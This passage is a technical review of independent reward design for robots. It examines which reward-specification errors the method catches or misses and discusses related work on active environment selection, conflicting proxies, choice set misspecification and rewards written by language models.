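Participants in all five studies copied a trajectory that the researchers gave them. Ratner and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a real designer has to decide what the robot should do. She also has to judge whether a motion is good enough, whereas someone copying a path can see when the task is finished. Her standard may change from one environment to the next. In the experiments, a single hidden reward generated every target, so one true reward was guaranteed to lie behind all the proxies.

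They also guaranteed that the features were sufficient. The hidden reward used the same features as the sliders, so some setting of the sliders reproduced every target trajectory. Muslimani and colleagues made the same assumption in their Lunar Lander study. Such experiments test whether people can find suitable weights once someone else has chosen the right features, but in practice the designer has to choose the features too.

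Regret is only as meaningful as the reward used to calculate it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that official benchmark rewards can miss what people care about. In that study, nine of the trained programs earned more than 75% of the official reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, but both raters judged all nine movements unnatural. Ratner and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the hidden reward as the true one. However, their participants never judged the robot's behavior in the new environments, so the studies don't show whether people would have noticed or valued the reduction in regret.

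The participants were crowd workers rather than engineers, who might tune a joint reward more quickly and so benefit less from dividing the work. But training does not prevent basic mistakes. In the hungry-thirsty experiment by Booth and colleagues, 83% of the trained participants set their rewards by ranking how good each situation was, and most did not consider how the rewards would add up over time.

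Testing a reward also took much less time in these studies than it often does in reinforcement learning. A planner computed the new trajectory from the slider settings, whereas Booth and colleagues' participants had to train a program for each test and tried only 4.1 different rewards on average in a one-hour session. Ratner and colleagues expect independent design to be especially useful when each test is slow or expensive, because designers should need fewer rounds of tuning. Their studies support this only indirectly, because they report the total time and participants' answers about whether a method "took fewer runs", but not the number of runs.

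Later studies of reward design have recruited small numbers of specialists. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between finished rewards for the hungry-thirsty task, with and without an alignment score. With the score, participants chose a reward that led to good performance 41% more often and reported less mental effort. Each person worked under both conditions, as in the divide-and-conquer studies. In the later Lunar Lander study, the researchers assigned each person to only one condition so that experience with one could not affect the other. Testing independent design this way would remove order effects, but it would need more participants because it could not compare each person's results under both methods.

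No one appears to have replicated the comparison between independent and joint design. He and Dragan asked 14 robotics experts to write rewards for their own driving preferences, but they compared ways of choosing the environments. More recent research has focused on automated reward design. The software behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* implements 14 published methods, but not independent reward design.

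## Which reward errors the method catches and which it misses

Independent reward design corrects wrong weights on features the designer has already defined, an error Pan and colleagues call misweighting. In the terrain example, her proxy for environment A gave water no penalty. The method still inferred a penalty of almost 9, because her choice in B showed how much she wanted to avoid water. The method is less good at handling errors that lie outside the weights or come from the designer's own judgment.

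### Features absent from the training environments

Suppose the robot encounters ice, which was in neither A nor B. Before seeing the proxies, it considered every ice penalty from 0 to 10 equally likely. Ice affected no route in training, so the posterior for its penalty is the same as the prior, with a mean of 5. If the robot can cross either one cell of ice or two of mud, it compares a penalty of 5 for the ice with 6 for the mud. It takes the ice, as it would with firm evidence that the penalty was 5, even though the true penalty could be 10. With risk-averse planning, the robot would choose the mud, but Ratner and colleagues plan with the mean.

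Mindermann and colleagues name the same gap as a limitation of their own method and suggest choosing the training environments deliberately. He and Dragan built a system that does this. After each proxy, the robot searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one that would teach it the most about the true reward:

gain(M) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | proxy for M)]

H is the entropy of the posterior, which is high when many different rewards remain plausible. The second term is the entropy the robot expects to remain after the designer writes a proxy for environment M. To keep the calculation manageable, the robot looks only one environment ahead and assumes the designer would write the true reward. An environment with ice beside other terrain would score well, because different ice penalties lead to different routes there.

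The designer can either write a proxy reward for the new environment alone (independent mode) or revise a single reward until it works in the new environment and all the earlier ones (joint mode).

He and Dragan tested both modes with simulated designers. A car had to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway, among two other cars and two traffic cones, and its reward was a weighted sum of six features. They compared the informative environments with randomly chosen ones and with "difficult" ones, in which cars and cones stood close to the merging car. The informative environments led to lower regret in both modes (p < 0.05) and exposed more faults in the current reward. For example, the car crashed on a fairly empty road that the difficulty measure would have ranked as easy.

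Every environment in this experiment contained the same kinds of objects, and only their starting positions varied. The results show that the system finds informative arrangements of familiar objects, but the experiment didn't test features that were missing at first. The system could propose an icy road only if someone had put ice in the simulator.

In a second study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution designed rewards for the driving they preferred, over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. There was no known true reward to measure regret against, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violations, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The informative environments led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also gave poor ratings to some driving that involved none of these violations, such as narrowly missing another car. The paper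 doesn't specify whether the experts worked in independent or joint mode, so the results support choosing environments actively but can't be used to evaluate independent design.

### Features nobody defined

If the household arm's elbow knocks over the vase, no setting of the four weights can penalize the collision, and the inference can't add a fifth feature. The designer has to notice the problem herself. Working on one room at a time may help, because if no slider setting gives an acceptable motion in a single room, the problem must be in the features. A designer who tunes a joint reward may instead attribute the failure to a conflict between rooms.

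After the designer adds a feature for the elbow's distance from the vase, she doesn't have to design new proxies for the earlier rooms. He and Dragan describe how the robot can reuse her old ones, although these have only four weights and the new ones have five. For each old proxy, the robot measures how near the elbow came to the vase in the trajectory that proxy produced. It then starts again from the prior, now over five weights, and multiplies in the likelihoods of all the proxies. It also has to recompute every normalizer, because the space of possible proxies has gained a dimension. He and Dragan report no experiment with this procedure.

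Adding features one at a time works only if someone sees each failure in time. For a sufficiently capable system, this can require too much of the designer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a theoretical paper, proves that under certain conditions a fixed reward for outcomes is safe only if she supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Those conditions describe systems that are far more capable than a household robot arm and that are harmless when they act randomly but harmful when they skillfully pursue the wrong goal.

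### Repeated mistakes

The inference multiplies the proxies' likelihoods as if the designer had chosen each one independently. Suppose the arm can pass a table on the left or on the right. Under the first hypothesis, passing on the left earns 1 more in true reward, and under the second, passing on the right does. Half of the possible proxies lead to each side, and β is 1. A proxy that sends the arm left then favors the first hypothesis by e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Five such proxies favor it by e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1. If the two hypotheses start equally likely, the probability of the first rises from 0.73 after one proxy to 0.993 after five.

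This confidence is justified if the designer made five separate judgments. But suppose the simulator's camera angle hides how close the arm comes to the vase on the left, so she accepts the same bad motion in all five rooms. The five proxies then contain no more information than one, but the robot still becomes almost certain of the wrong hypothesis. Adding more rooms with the same camera angle would make it even more certain.

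Dividing β by five would bring the odds back to e to 1. This is correct if the five mistakes have a single cause, but it discards useful evidence if the judgments are independent. The robot can't tell from the proxies alone which case applies. A more direct remedy is to vary the conditions under which the designer judges the robot, for example by showing each motion from several angles or asking a second person.

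He and Dragan's simulations show that the inference can tolerate a different kind of error. The simulated designers had a β of at most 0.1, but the robot assumed a β of 1, which far overstated their reliability. The inferred reward still did better than the designer's own latest proxy. But these designers erred at random, and random errors tend to cancel as proxies accumulate. He and Dragan's joint mode also counts some evidence repeatedly. It treats each revised reward as independent of the earlier ones and scores it on every environment so far, so after five rounds the behavior in the first environment has been counted five times.

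### Contradictory proxies

Two proxies can have very different weights without contradicting each other. The designer's proxies in the terrain example, (1, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3), differ in every weight, yet the reward (1, 3, 9) explains both of her choices. Proxies conflict only when no single candidate reward explains the behavior they all produce.

A missing feature can cause such a conflict. Suppose environment C offers the same choice as A, between two cells of grass and one of mud, but the mud in C is dry. The designer wants the robot to take the grass in A and the mud in C. She can write a working proxy for each, so neither environment alone reveals that the reward needs a feature for wetness. A candidate reward that scores the mud route 3 lower than the grass route has a likelihood of 0.95 in A and 0.05 in C, for a product of 0.05. A candidate that scores the two routes equally has a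 likelihood of 0.5 in each, for a product of 0.25. The inference favors the tie, although the designer had a clear preference both times. More pairs like this would make the robot more certain of the tie, when they should make it less confident in its model.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied this problem for two rewards. They argue that when the rewards conflict because of a wrong assumption, the robot should fall back on a broader range of possibilities. They also show that a compromise can be worse than following either reward alone. To adapt their example, suppose a delivery robot can take a main road that scores 1 for speed and 0 for quiet, a back street that scores 0 for speed and 1 for quiet, or a path across a lawn that scores 0.8 on both. One reward counts only speed and the other only quiet, so the robot would not cross the lawn under either one. If it adds the rewards together,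 the lawn scores 1.6 and the other routes score 1 each, so it crosses the lawn.

Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, treats the two rewards as correct descriptions of two different tasks. It draws a random proportion, say 70%, and simulates a set of trips in which 70% follow the first reward and 30% follow the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior, to find one reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this with other proportions gives a distribution over rewards. Each of these rewards leads to behavior whose average features lie between those of the two original behaviors. Neither original behavior crosses the lawn, so the resulting behavior doesn't either.

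This gives a worst-case guarantee. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of any mixture lies between the values of the two original behaviors. If the main road is worth 10 and the back street 4, a 70/30 mixture is worth 8.2, and no mixture is worth less than 4. Adding the rewards offers no such protection, because the lawn could be worth −20. But the guarantee applies only in the environment where the robot compared the two behaviors, and it doesn't help if both are bad.

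The method also reduces the chance of including the true reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this in a small simulated kitchen where one reward strongly favors cake, the other strongly favors toast, and both mildly favor pasta. The robot can turn its flour into dough, which is good for cake or toast but not for pasta. Under Multitask Inverse Reward Design, it makes the dough because neither reward would have led it to make pasta. But if both strong weights were mistakes, the person wanted pasta and the robot has already used the flour. A variant called MIRD-IF takes each weight from either reward, which allows for this possibility, so the robot leaves the flour alone. This makes it safer when both strong weights are wrong but less useful when one of the two rewards is right. Both versions must run inverse reinforcement learning for every sampled reward, which the researchers warn could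 take too much computation to be practical in realistic environments.

### Proxies the designer never considered

To interpret a choice, the robot needs to know what the alternatives were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. The paper lists proxy rewards among the kinds of feedback with this problem. In independent reward design, the normalizer covers every combination of weights in the allowed range. A designer who tries six slider settings and keeps the best has rejected five alternatives, but the robot assumes that she rejected every other combination too.

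Freedman and colleagues measured the effect with simulated people who demonstrated routes through grid worlds containing lava. Wrong assumptions about the available routes often made no difference to the robot's later behavior, and the median loss was zero for every kind of error. The worst errors occurred when the person and the robot's list each had routes that the other lacked, and only the robot's list included the best one. The average loss was 2.06 in that case and 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's routes and more. In one example, the person chose the better of two bad routes, but every other route on the robot's list was shorter or had less lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted long routes through lava.

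They suggest assuming too many alternatives rather than too few, as the normalizer in independent reward design already does. But this isn't always safe. In another of their experiments, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's longer list included one that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. The robot treated the person's route through the lava as a deliberate rejection of the lava-free one and learned a badly wrong reward.

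The procedure for adding features creates the same problem. When the robot recomputes the old normalizers with five weights, it assumes that the designer could have penalized the elbow in the earlier rooms, even though that slider didn't exist yet. If the elbow passed close to a vase there, the robot counts this as evidence that she didn't mind. Restricting the old normalizers to proxies without the elbow feature would avoid the mistake. Mindermann and colleagues' method removes the uncertainty about which alternatives the designer had when it asks her to choose from a short list of rewards.

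### Rewards written by language models

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduced the BIRD benchmark, reports that language models revising a reward also mainly adjust its weights. The researchers measured the distance between the generated rewards and the benchmark's own reward in 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one combination and rose in ten. The revisions could improve the robot's score without bringing its reward any closer to the benchmark's.

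A high score didn't guarantee acceptable behavior either. The researchers traced the unnatural movements of the high-scoring humanoids to the official reward. They scripted one humanoid to hop while facing backward and another to rock in place, and both earned scores comparable to those of the trained programs. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. If a reward has no term for force, neither a language model nor independent reward design can fix it by changing the weights.

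Some systems do add terms. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a model that can interpret images watches the trained robot and describes what went wrong. One humanoid was supposed to push a package with its hands but leaned on it with its torso. The system added a term for contact with both hands and made the reward for moving the package depend on that contact. Over five rounds, the robot's score for following the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using only numerical results, scored 0.28, and its robot threw the package. However, another model assigned these scores. The BIRD researchers also found that people watching videos of humanoids often couldn't judge whether a task had succeeded. The viewers' ratings correlated only weakly (0.26) with the benchmark's scores.

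No published system appears to use inference to combine rewards that language models wrote for separate environments. *RF-Agent* (2026) is similar in that it prompts a model to combine the best components of several earlier rewards, given their training results, but those rewards are all for the same task and the model chooses how to merge them. *GRACE* (2025) produces a single reward for many levels of a game-like environment, but infers it from demonstrations.

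A language model could easily write one proxy per environment, but the inference would need a realistic estimate of how reliable those proxies are. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average generated reward fails, so users need many runs to find a good one. A single model would also probably repeat its mistakes across environments, and the inference would count each repetition as new evidence.

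The larger obstacle is computation. To evaluate a proxy, the robot needs to know what behavior the proxy produces, which in reinforcement learning takes a full training run. A typical search in BIRD trains 40 programs. Estimating the normalizers from 1,000 sampled proxies in each of five environments would take 5,000 training runs, or 125 times as many. Choosing informative environments takes even more computation. He and Dragan solved 32,000 planning problems for each proposal, one for every pairing of 500 candidate rewards with 64 environments. This took four minutes because they used a simple driving simulator and could plan about 158 trajectories per second in large batches. If each problem required an hour of training, one proposal would take more than three and a half years of computing time.

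Short lists of rewards would reduce the computation needed. Mindermann and colleagues drew their questions from a pool of 100 rewards, which would require 100 training runs per environment in reinforcement learning. He and Dragan suggest training a fast planner that can produce a trajectory for any reward without retraining each time, but they left this to future work.
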